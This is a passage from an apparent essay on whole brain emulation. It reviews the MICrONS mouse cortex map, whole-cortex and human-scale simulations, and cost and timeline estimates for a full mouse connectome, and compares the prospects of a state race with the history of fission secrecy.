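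By October 2026, the female map had been public for two years, long enough for governments to respond in an annual budget, but the *Cell* paper was only five weeks old. Even a clear lack of response to the fly maps would not show that governments would ignore a mouse emulation, because they have less reason to hurry while human emulation still looks decades away.

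## The mouse cortex: a mapped cubic millimetre and a whole-cortex simulation

In 1979 Francis Crick cited the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something neuroscientists could not reasonably ask for. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a large part of this for the visual cortex of one mouse. Naddaf (2025), in *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*, puts the mapped piece at about 0.2 per cent of the animal's brain.

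In November of the same year, another team presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex. It had about eighty times as many neurons as the map, but nobody had measured its wiring in any single mouse.

### Recording the mouse, then slicing its brain

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes work that passed through three laboratories, starting at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas. The team there used a mouse whose excitatory neurons carried a protein that glows when the cell is active. They held the mouse's head still under a microscope while it walked on a treadmill and watched a screen, which mostly showed ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a virtual environment. Over about a week they made 14 scans of roughly 84 minutes each, while a camera followed the mouse's eye. Each scan covered only part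 of the tissue, and together they cover an estimated 75,909 neurons.

The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where researchers removed the same piece of cortex. A machine cut it into 27,972 slices about 40 nanometres thick over 12 days, while people watched in shifts around the clock, ready to stop the machine if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices. Researchers at Princeton then aligned the images and used software to trace the cells.

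To find the recorded neurons in the electron microscope images, experts used blood vessels and cell bodies visible in both sets of images as landmarks, and matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Software proposed matches for roughly 30,000 to 37,000 neurons, and its matches agreed with the experts' 83 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the method.

### How much of the map people checked

The mapped tissue contains more than 200,000 cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 120,000 of them are neurons. Software detected 524 million synapses. In samples that people checked by hand, 96 per cent of the detected synapses were real, and the software had found 89 per cent of the synapses present.

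The software also did well with dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. About 99 per cent of the synapses it assigned to a neuron's dendrites belonged there. Axons are thinner, and the software often broke them into fragments or attached them to the wrong cell. A change of knife had divided the tissue into two blocks, and proofreaders worked only on the larger one, which has 84,035 separately traced neurons. By September 2024, they had corrected the axons of 1,433 of these neurons, or 1.7 per cent, and had followed some of those axons much further than others.

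Correcting an axon took between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. If the average axon takes a week, the other 82,600 would take about 1,600 person-years, compared with 33 person-years for proofreading the whole female fly brain.

A corrected neuron provides a lot of information about its connections. Bae and colleagues describe one with 1,412 outgoing synapses. Of these, 1,053 lead to cells the software could identify, and nearly all the rest lead to loose fragments. For 365 of the synapses, the team also had a recording of the receiving neuron's activity.

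The technology news site GeekWire reports that MICrONS cost $100 million and involved more than 150 researchers. The main publications came out nine years after the project started in 2016, although recording from this mouse and slicing and imaging its brain tissue took well under a year. An earlier stage of the project mapped a piece of cortex about 300 times smaller.

### Do similar neurons connect?

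Activity and wiring data from the same animal let researchers test the old idea that cortical neurons which respond alike tend to connect. Earlier experiments had supported it, but mostly in small pieces of tissue and within a single layer. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) tested it across several layers and visual areas, starting with 148 neurons whose axon reconstructions had been corrected and 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them.

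An axon might grow through a patch of similar neurons and connect with whatever it met there. To allow for this, the team looked at near misses, meaning neurons whose dendrites came within five micrometres of the axon but received no synapse from it. They compared these with the connected neurons and with neurons in the same region that the axon never approached.

The researchers measured similarity with a "digital twin", an artificial neural network they had trained to predict how each recorded neuron would respond to a video. They ran it on 250 new clips and calculated how closely each pair of neurons' predicted responses rose and fell together. In other mice, they confirmed that correlations calculated this way matched those in real recordings.

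A neuron's responses were most similar to those of the neurons it connected to, less similar to those of neurons its axon passed closely without forming a synapse, and least similar to those of neurons its axon never approached. The pattern held within the primary visual area, within the higher visual areas, and in both directions between them. Axons therefore tend to grow near neurons that respond similarly, and among the neurons they reach, they are more likely to form synapses with the more similar ones. Most close passes produce no synapse. In the primary visual area, an axon formed only about 1.1 synapses per millimetre of dendrite within five micrometres of it.

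The digital twin represents what a neuron responds to separately from where in the animal's field of view it responds. A neuron's axon tended to run near neurons that were similar to it in either way. But once the axon was close enough to another neuron to form a synapse, generally only similarity in what the two neurons responded to made a synapse more likely. Neurons that shared an input were also more alike than this rule alone would predict.

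Ding and colleagues then trained a small artificial network to classify images, and it developed a similar pattern of connections. Deleting connections between similar units damaged its performance more than deleting random connections of the same strength. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the pattern is useful in the brain.

These are all average tendencies. Across 6,608 connected pairs, the correlation between how similar two neurons were and how large their synapse was was only 0.032. This is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in synapse size. The team may have missed some connections and counted those neurons as near misses, which would make the link between similarity and wiring look weaker than it is. Even so, a rule like this would be little help to someone building an emulation who had to work out each neuron's behaviour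 from its anatomy.

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, a companion paper, describes the network behind the digital twin, which gave the most accurate predictions of this mouse's neural activity. Researchers trained the network on videos, recorded activity and measurements of the mouse's behaviour, without using the wiring, and only afterwards used it to predict anatomical properties of the neurons. Whole brain emulation needs to predict activity from anatomy instead, although the same recordings could help to test an emulation of this piece of cortex.

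### A whole cortex from pooled data

The whole-cortex simulation ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute led the work, and their team presented it at a supercomputing conference in St. Louis. According to the university's announcement, UEC (2025), the model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions.

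Each simulated neuron is a branching tree of compartments. The program calculates the ion flow and voltage in each compartment, as the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* explains. Shiu's fly model is much less detailed and treats each neuron as a single point. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post, reports that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The model leaves out learning and neuromodulators, and the published run shows a cortex at rest, with no visual, movement or memory task to perform.

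GeekWire (2025) reports that the modellers used the Allen Cell Types Database and the Allen Connectivity Atlas. The database describes how different kinds of neuron look and respond. The atlas combines experiments on many mice to show how strongly one region projects to another. Neither shows which individual neurons connect in any one mouse, so the modellers had to generate connections that fit the averages.

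| | MICrONS map | Fugaku simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the brain | About a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | The whole cortex |
| Neurons | About 120,000 | Almost 10 million |
| Synapses | 524 million detected | 26 billion |
| Source of the wiring | Images of one mouse | Data pooled from many mice |
| Recorded activity from the same animal | About 75,900 neurons | None, since it copies no particular animal |
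| Does it run? | No | Yes, about 32 times slower than life |

A simulated cortex built from averages may behave realistically without working the way a real one does. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac made a related criticism of the Blue Brain Project's detailed model of part of a rat's cortex, objecting that its wiring was realistic only statistically.

An earlier Allen Institute model, which represented about 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex in detail, is an example of a misleading match. The team compared its firing rates and responses to moving patterns with recordings from real mice. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a later study tested a different measurement, the pattern of electric currents across the cortex, and found that the model disagreed with the recordings. The researchers improved the match by adjusting connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. Without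 a further test on new data, nobody can tell whether such changes make the model more biologically accurate or only fit it to the existing recordings.

### Is computing power or data scarcer?

Computers could simulate a mouse-sized network long before anyone had mapped even a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a simulation of 8 million neurons, with 6,300 synapses each, on BlueGene/L, an IBM supercomputer of the 2000s. Its total of about 50 billion synapses is nearly twice that of the Fugaku model. The Fugaku team improved on earlier work by simulating each cell in much more detail, which did not require a better wiring map.

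In September 2026 a Chinese group simulated a much larger network, with 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, *CerebroSim*, 2026). Those numbers are about the same as in a human brain. The group took the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which shows large bundles of fibres but no individual synapses. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, so nearly all the fine detail had to come from the modellers' rules.

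To save memory, their program can recalculate synapses when it needs them instead of storing them. This is possible only because a rule generated the synapses. The measured strengths of a real person's synapses could not be recalculated this way, so a computer would have to store them. LineShine could probably do that, since the processors in the run had roughly 100 bytes of memory for each simulated synapse. But the measurements are missing, and Feng and colleagues write that detailed data "remain scarce".

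Arkhipov takes a similar view of his own model. According to GeekWire, he thinks simulations of a brain the size of a monkey's are within reach, but that making them realistic will require much more experimental data.

Hardware would still be a serious obstacle if a human emulation needed as much detail as the Fugaku model. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that the Fugaku run performed 7.31 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it ran 32 times slower than real time, each simulated second took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the same number of operations per neuron, simulating a human brain in real time would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second. This is about a fifth of the 10²² that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 for a model of this type, and about 800 times LineShine's theoretical peak.

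In practice the gap is even larger, because these simulations reach only a small fraction of a computer's peak speed. The Fugaku run achieved less than 2 per cent of the machine's capacity as reported by GeekWire, and CerebroSim achieved about 1 per cent of its processors' peak speed. Memory and the links between processors are again the main constraints. An emulation that ran slower than real time would need less hardware.

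For a mouse, then, data is clearly scarcer than computing power, and the same is true for a human if simple spiking neurons are enough. Bostrom expects animal emulations to give warning in two cases, and one of them, in which computing power is the last technology to mature, is now less likely. Computing power could still mature last if human emulation needs many compartments per neuron.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that microscopes can record individual neurons only in roughly the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, because tissue scatters light. With more money, researchers could repeat the MICrONS experiment in other parts of this outer region, but a map of the whole brain would still come with recordings from only a fraction of its neurons.

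### An intelligence agency and an open map

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence services, started MICrONS. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the goal was to apply the brain's computational logic to machine learning. NIH later helped fund the work. The programme shows that an intelligence agency may fund brain maps in the hope of brain-inspired AI, without any interest in copying a brain. The map was not a trigger for a state race to emulate the brain, since the programme began nine years before the result and was not meant to achieve emulation.

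The consortium published its images, traced cells and recordings online, with free software for using them. Laboratories in any country can use the same data as the Americans who paid for it. An intelligence agency's involvement did not stop the consortium from sharing its data at this stage.

It is much weaker evidence about later stages. A map of 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain gives nobody a military or economic advantage, and secrecy would have made it harder to recruit university scientists, who need to publish. Those reasons for openness would be weaker if a laboratory found neuron models that turned maps into working emulations, because the models would be far more valuable than the map and easier to hide. The published map also does not show what IARPA learned about machine learning, or whether the agency used what it learned.

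In an Allen Institute announcement, a former IARPA programme manager called MICrONS a "moonshot investment" and said it had set the stage for mapping a whole brain, but this did not commit the agency to paying for one. NIH, in *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, presented the result as part of a series of advances in understanding the brain. It also funds a project that lets outside scientists request corrections to particular parts of the map. NIH's $150 million programme to develop methods for larger maps began in 2023, so it was not a response to the 2025 papers.

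The Japanese response to the Fugaku simulation looks similar. The work had Japanese public funding, and Brain/MINDS, the national brain-mapping programme, reported it in a short news item, *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation Composed of 9 Million Biophysical Neurons* (2025). CerebroSim followed ten months later on a Chinese national supercomputer, but it was not necessarily a rival's response, because interest in simulations of that size predates the Fugaku work. *Digital Twin Brain* described a platform for simulating the whole human brain in 2023. Feng and colleagues say their purpose is to study brain disorders and test possible treatments.

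It is not known how other governments reacted to either result, or whether any defence ministry took an interest. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that emulating a mouse, which neither MICrONS nor the Fugaku team has done, will be the milestone most likely to bring massive investment in human emulation.

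## The planned map of a whole mouse brain

American and British funders have so far paid for pieces of a mouse brain map and for tools that might produce the rest. Cost estimates for the whole map range from about $100 million to more than $20 billion, and most of the gap depends on how much software can replace human checking.

### Who is paying, and for what

*The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020) discusses the value of a whole mouse connectome. Advisers to the director of NIH, including several of the paper's authors, had already named such a map as a "transformative project". In 2023 NIH launched BRAIN CONNECTS, with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. NINDS's *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects to develop innovative technologies* lists three that develop electron microscopy for the mouse brain. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026),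 the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. NJIT's grant listing, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, describes an "anticipated 10-year program" with a further application deadline in February 2027.

One of the largest projects, led by Harvard with Google and the Allen Institute among its members, planned to spend $33 million mapping 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. NIH's *A Center for High-throughput Integrative Mouse Connectomics* (2024) presents this as a test of methods that could scale to the whole brain, which is 50 times larger. In 2025 the government cancelled the project's grant along with others at Harvard, as The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported. Harvard set aside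 $250 million of its own for research that had lost grants, and in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the mapping seemed to be continuing without NIH money.

The Allen Institute leads a second project, covering up to 10 cubic millimetres along a loop that joins the cortex to deeper regions. It received about $6.1 million in its first year, and NIH's *Center for a pipeline of high throughput integrated volumetric electron microscopy* (2024) records another $5.6 million for 2024. The grant runs to August 2028. The team plans to use two microscopes with 91 electron beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes.

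In September 2026 the University of Vermont announced a five-year, $19 million imaging centre funded by the National Science Foundation. Davi Bock, who leads it, ran the laboratory that took the 21 million images behind the female fly map, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Mouse neurons are only one of the centre's subjects. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) reports that the pilot projects include one on the eyes of sharks and other animals and one on single-celled organisms.

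E11 Bio, a non-profit funded by philanthropy, has the boldest timetable. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, predicted that E11 Bio could help produce a map of a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. Google Research has been more cautious. It compared the hippocampus project to the early years of the Human Genome Project, when scientists sequenced a small part of the genome while they improved their tools.

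The British charity Wellcome recommended a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years in its 2023 report *Scaling up connectomics*. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology has a narrower plan. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a request for the country's first multibeam electron microscope, to study insects, simpler vertebrates and the parts of the mouse brain below the cortex. *The Connectome for Beginners*, from the Cambridge health partnership CUHP, says the laboratory wants to go on to map a whole brain.

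It is unclear whether China, Japan or the European Union is paying for a mouse map at this level of detail. The best-known Chinese work has been on simulation. Schons describes a 2024 run at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time, with wiring extrapolated from a brain scan of one of the researchers. A Chinese mapping programme could change the timetable and how other governments see their own projects.

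### From billions to $100 million

According to Schons's summary, the Wellcome report estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Wellcome estimated that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, or 6,700 people working full time for 15 years.

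Even Wellcome's figure works out to only about three hours per neuron, which is faster than proofreaders have often managed in mice. Schons says one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, and at 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would need 1.4 million person-years. The true average may well be far below 40 hours, because about 52 million of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are very small.

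Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million. The table shows roughly how the cost could fall that far. The first column uses Payne's breakdown of the Wellcome estimate, with Schons's range for imaging. Payne claims the imaging and tracing savings for E11 Bio's method, while Schons reports the proofreading savings for a different tool, Google's PATHFINDER.

| Stage | Wellcome's estimate | Claimed saving | Cost after the saving |
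|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 10 times | $20–30 million |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons | $800 million | 10 to 100 times | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 80 times | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $120–370 million |

So $100 million is slightly too low even if every saving works and all can be combined. With the other stages at their cheapest, that budget would leave $72 million for proofreading, which would have to become 100 to 300 times cheaper. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons puts the first mouse map "in the low hundreds of millions" and later ones in the tens of millions, which fits the table better.

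The savings also probably wouldn't combine so neatly. PATHFINDER traces neurons in greyscale images, while E11 Bio colours the neurons so that software can tell them apart more easily. The two methods might prevent many of the same errors.

### What the new methods have done so far

Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue so that light microscopes can do work that once required electron microscopes. Reliable tracing needs a resolution of a few tens of nanometres, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Zanichelli and colleagues report that a method called LICONN achieves this in mouse cortex by expanding the tissue about 16 times. LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours.

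A mouse brain is about 500,000 times larger. At LICONN's speed, imaging it once would take about 370 years on one microscope, or five years on 74. The ExA-SPIM microscope records image data 56 times as quickly and costs $175,000 to $250,000. It has imaged entire mouse brains in a day per colour, but at a resolution far too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, imaging a mouse brain would take less than seven years on one microscope.

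The chemistry also has to work on larger pieces. HigherGov, a site that tracks American public spending, lists an NIH grant to test whether 16-fold expansion works on regions bigger than a cubic millimetre, about ten times the present limit. Researchers can expand larger brains in small blocks, but they then have to match up the cut neurons at every boundary.

E11 Bio uses protein barcodes to tell neighbouring neurons apart. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins, and each neuron makes a random mixture of them. Staining then shows which proteins each piece of neuron contains. If each protein is counted as either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so it would take at least 27 proteins for every neuron to be able to have a different barcode.

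Tracing software doesn't need that many, because it only has to distinguish fragments that might belong together. If all the barcodes were equally common and a fragment had 1,000 candidate neighbours, the chance that any of them shared its barcode would be about 0.4 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because real barcodes are not equally common and stains can be misleading.

In a test on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with conventional single-colour images. The whole brain is 50,000 times larger than that sample. Payne planned to increase the imaged volume tenfold every year, which would reach a whole brain in 4.7 years. He expected to publish the first results in early 2025, but E11 Bio (2025) announced the release of the method that October.

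Barcodes may help much less with a human map. Living cells have to make the proteins, so a donor would presumably need to receive the viruses before death. Expansion microscopy and automated proofreading don't have this requirement.

PATHFINDER was trained to recognise the shapes of real neurons, using thousands that people had already checked. When tracing software identifies two fragments that might belong together, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the joined shape is for a neuron. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Zanichelli and colleagues say the latest methods bring the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging, which would make it affordable to reconstruct a whole cubic millimetre of mammalian brain.

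Of the three advances, automated proofreading is closest to working at a useful scale, but no published mouse or fly map yet shows the full saving. Proofreaders had corrected only a small fraction of the axons in the mapped cubic millimetre, and the male fly map took no less labour per neuron than the female one. Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, at which a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of computer time, the work would be cheap. If they are hours of human checking, it would take about 3,700 person-years and cost $260–780 million at the wages that Wellcome's figures imply.

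### Cost per neuron and storage

Between the worm map and recent work on small animals, the price of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 to about $100, halving about every five years. At that rate, it would reach $1 in about 2060. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* forecasts $1 by 2030, which assumes that the new methods will lower the price much faster. Mouse neurons are also harder to map than the ones behind the $100 figure. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

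Dividing a budget by the number of neurons gives the price that mapping would have to reach.

| Total budget | Price per neuron for a mouse map | Price per neuron for a human map |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.43 | $0.0012 |
| $1 billion | $14 | $0.012 |
| $10 billion | $143 | $0.12 |
| $100 billion | $1,430 | $1.16 |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* treats $1 billion as a plausible budget for mapping a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one. Starting from $1,000 per neuron, the price would have to fall by a factor of about 70 for the mouse and 860 for the human. Schons's figure of $100 million for a mouse would require a factor of 700. If laboratories map a mouse brain for that amount, they will have achieved most of the price reduction needed for a $100 billion human map, though human neurons may cost more to trace.

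The images also take up an enormous amount of storage. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, which at a resolution of 10 nanometres comes to 5 × 10¹⁷ points. At two bytes per point, that is the exabyte mentioned earlier. At 25 nanometres, the same brain needs only 64 petabytes, about a sixteenth as much. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would need 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes at 10 nanometres.

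Payne says keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times Schons's entire budget. A cheap mouse map therefore depends on compressing the data as the microscopes produce it. One program shrinks such images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that maximum, a $1 billion bill would fall to about $8 million. If Payne's price refers to the 500 petabytes that Wellcome expected for a mouse, storing the images of a human brain would cost $31–44 billion even after compression.

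### From a mouse map to a human emulation

Schons gives the most detailed dated forecast. He expects researchers to emulate a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. If they succeed, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

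The lead time from a mouse map to the first human emulation depends on when the map appears. The table uses 2048 as the date of that emulation, and 2098 as the latest date in Schons's range.

| Date of the mouse map | Whose estimate | Lead time if human emulation comes in 2048 | If it comes in 2098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Payne | 19 years | 69 years |
| 2031 | Schons | 17 years | 67 years |
| 2033–2038 | Wellcome | 10–15 years | 60–65 years |

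The short lead times in the bottom row are less likely than they look, because if the mouse map took until 2038, whatever delayed it would probably delay the human emulation too.

Much of the uncertainty comes from modelling. The best recordings in mice follow about a million neurons, twice a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, the target Schons uses, would require collecting data 7,000 times as fast. He doesn't expect this in the near term. The alternative is to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which he calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored. If that approach fails, the mouse map could go decades without leading to an emulation, as the worm's has.

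Schons's cost estimates for a human brain also depend on further progress. He puts the first human map at about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage, which is more than he expects the whole emulation to cost in the 2040s. He expects the first emulations to be generic models that combine data from many brains. An emulation of a particular person, with her memories and skills, would come later. A government that wanted copies of its best cryptographer would therefore have to wait longer than the table suggests.

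Capable AI may arrive before brain emulation. Schons took up emulation hoping it would help make AI safe, but he has become less sure of this because AI is developing so quickly. If capable AI comes first, states will also have less reason to want emulated workers. Schons estimates that even the simplest human brain simulation would need 20,000 GPUs. If each GPU rented for $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000 an hour. With capable AI available, probably only somebody who needed a particular person's knowledge or judgement would pay that much.

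### How much AI could shorten the interval

AI already does most of the tracing. Better systems might also fit the neuron models, design experiments and find the rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour. Schons expects extraordinary gains in some of these areas, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of steps, each dependent on the last. People still have to handle brain tissue, and chemistry limits how fast much of that work can go. Laboratories also have to buy specialised equipment, give people hands-on training and follow ethical rules on human tissue.

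How far this limits the gain depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose the interval from mouse map to human emulation would otherwise be *T* years, and AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster. If the steps have to follow one another, the new interval is

*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

The table uses Schons's 17 years.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Interval if that share goes 10 times faster | Interval if that share takes no time |
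|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.4 years | 8.5 years |
| 80% | 4.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 95% | 2.5 years | 0.9 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. Some of the slow steps take a fixed amount of time. To test whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze after a month as well as a real one, an experimenter has to wait a month for the real mouse. Other steps are slow mainly because laboratories are small, and more money would speed those up even without AI.

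Scanning is the clearest example. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, so one pass would take about 890,000 microscope-years at LICONN's speed, or 16,000 if a microscope could match ExA-SPIM's speed at LICONN's resolution. A government could finish one pass in a year with 16,000 of these faster microscopes, which would cost $2.8–4 billion, far less than Schons's $100 billion. It would also need thousands of staff or robots to prepare the tissue, and several passes to see the proteins.

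Faster AI progress after the mouse map would be especially awkward for anyone relying on a forecast made at the time, because it could only shorten the interval between the map and human emulation. A government told in 2031 to expect 17 years of warning might find in 2035 that it had three or four left. Faster progress before the map would bring both the map and human emulation forward, and might leave the interval much the same.

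### Trigger or ordinary science

Of the milestones that have both a projected date and some funding, a whole mouse map is the most likely to start a race. It would be the first complete map of a mammal's brain, including a cortex and the other main regions found in a human brain. It would show that the whole process of scanning and tracing works on a mammal, and officials could use its actual cost to estimate the cost of a human map. Governments would learn more from a working mouse emulation, but that would probably come later.

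Wellcome expects that only a handful of centres worldwide could image a whole mouse brain, so governments could easily see which countries had none. In its funding request, the British laboratory already describes a "time-critical opportunity to regain the UK's leadership", and asks whether people could make better AI by learning from brains. Payne lists blueprints for "powerful brain-inspired AI systems" among the benefits of a mouse map. An American intelligence agency paid for the cubic-millimetre map for a similar reason.

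These arguments would more naturally lead to a race for brain-inspired AI. The map would trigger a race for emulation only if it convinced some government that emulation itself was worth getting first. A map with convincing neuron models might be enough, but a map alone would leave officials unsure whether human emulation was 17 years away or 67.

A mouse map might pass as ordinary science for several reasons. Funders describe the work in terms of medicine and basic biology, as the Vermont centre does with its sharks and its hopes for Parkinson's disease. The American government was willing to cancel the Harvard grant in a dispute unrelated to brain maps. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* said the methods used for the fly map would enable work on larger brains, so a mouse map might look like the expected next step.

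The map will also probably arrive in stages. NIH's projects should produce pieces of 10 cubic millimetres before anyone attempts the rest, and E11 Bio plans to release larger volumes every year. Proofreading would probably continue long after imaging ended, with the data already online. Officials might have been reading about partial maps for a decade before anyone announced a complete one.

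## Public demonstrations that set off state programmes: fission, Sputnik and AlphaGo

People may expect a milestone for years and still be shocked when it arrives. In the summer of 1955 the American and Soviet governments each announced that they would launch a satellite, yet many Americans panicked when the Soviet one went up in October 1957. Within a year the American government had created a space agency, NASA. The discovery of nuclear fission and the victories of Google's AlphaGo program at the board game Go also came before new state programmes, though the link is less direct in those cases.

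### Fission and the attempt to keep it quiet

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, there would be a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's attempt to stop physicists from publishing on fission. Few of his colleagues shared his alarm. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!" Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team thought a bomb was many years away, if it came at all,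 but that nuclear power was much closer.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot about the danger. He says in his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He told Joliot to expect a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. None came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

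The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an American government history, quotes Szilard as saying later that he had little doubt that night that "the world was headed for grief". Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers, and at the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris, proposing that physicists submit papers as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but that journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

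Joliot refused on 7 April and said he would publish. He disliked secrecy on principle, he needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power research, and he could not believe that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees. An American news release had also wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.

On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. A chain reaction can continue only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission splits another atom. Columbia's estimate of two neutrons would require half of them to do so, which looked barely possible. At 3.5, the middle of the French range, 29 per cent would be enough. The true figure is about 2.5, which requires 40 per cent, so the French paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

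### The first government steps

According to Weart, the French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and some of them went to their governments. George Thomson decided to warn the British government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. The education ministry held a meeting on uranium on 29 April, a week after the paper appeared. Weart thinks the French result may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

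Newspaper readers heard about the danger too. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes a *New York Times* headline of 30 April 1939 that said a bit of uranium could wreck New York. But the German scientists had already written their letters by then, having understood the neutron count without help from the press.

The United States moved more slowly. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, Smyth says that American-born physicists were so unused to thinking about military uses that they hardly realised what needed to be done. A small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard did most of the early work to restrict publication and get government support. Several had fled Hitler or Mussolini and already saw Germany as the rival.

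Szilard and Albert Einstein helped bring about an official uranium committee under Lyman Briggs in October 1939, but the committee did almost nothing. When Szilard raised the question of secrecy again in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Most physicists in 1939 rightly thought a bomb was impractical, because the kind they had in mind would have needed tons of natural uranium. In the spring of 1940 physicists worked out two practical routes, one using a rare form of uranium and the other using plutonium, but published neither. The public discovery of fission led governments to start modest research programmes, but the results that made a bomb look feasible were secret. Brain emulation could follow the same pattern if laboratories published their brain maps but kept their neuron models secret.

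### Missing articles as a signal

By June 1940 German troops were overrunning France, and American physicists had become more willing to keep secrets. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, with no government involvement.

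Some of the secrecy was very effective. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and he agreed not to publish the measurement. German scientists got their own measurement wrong and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

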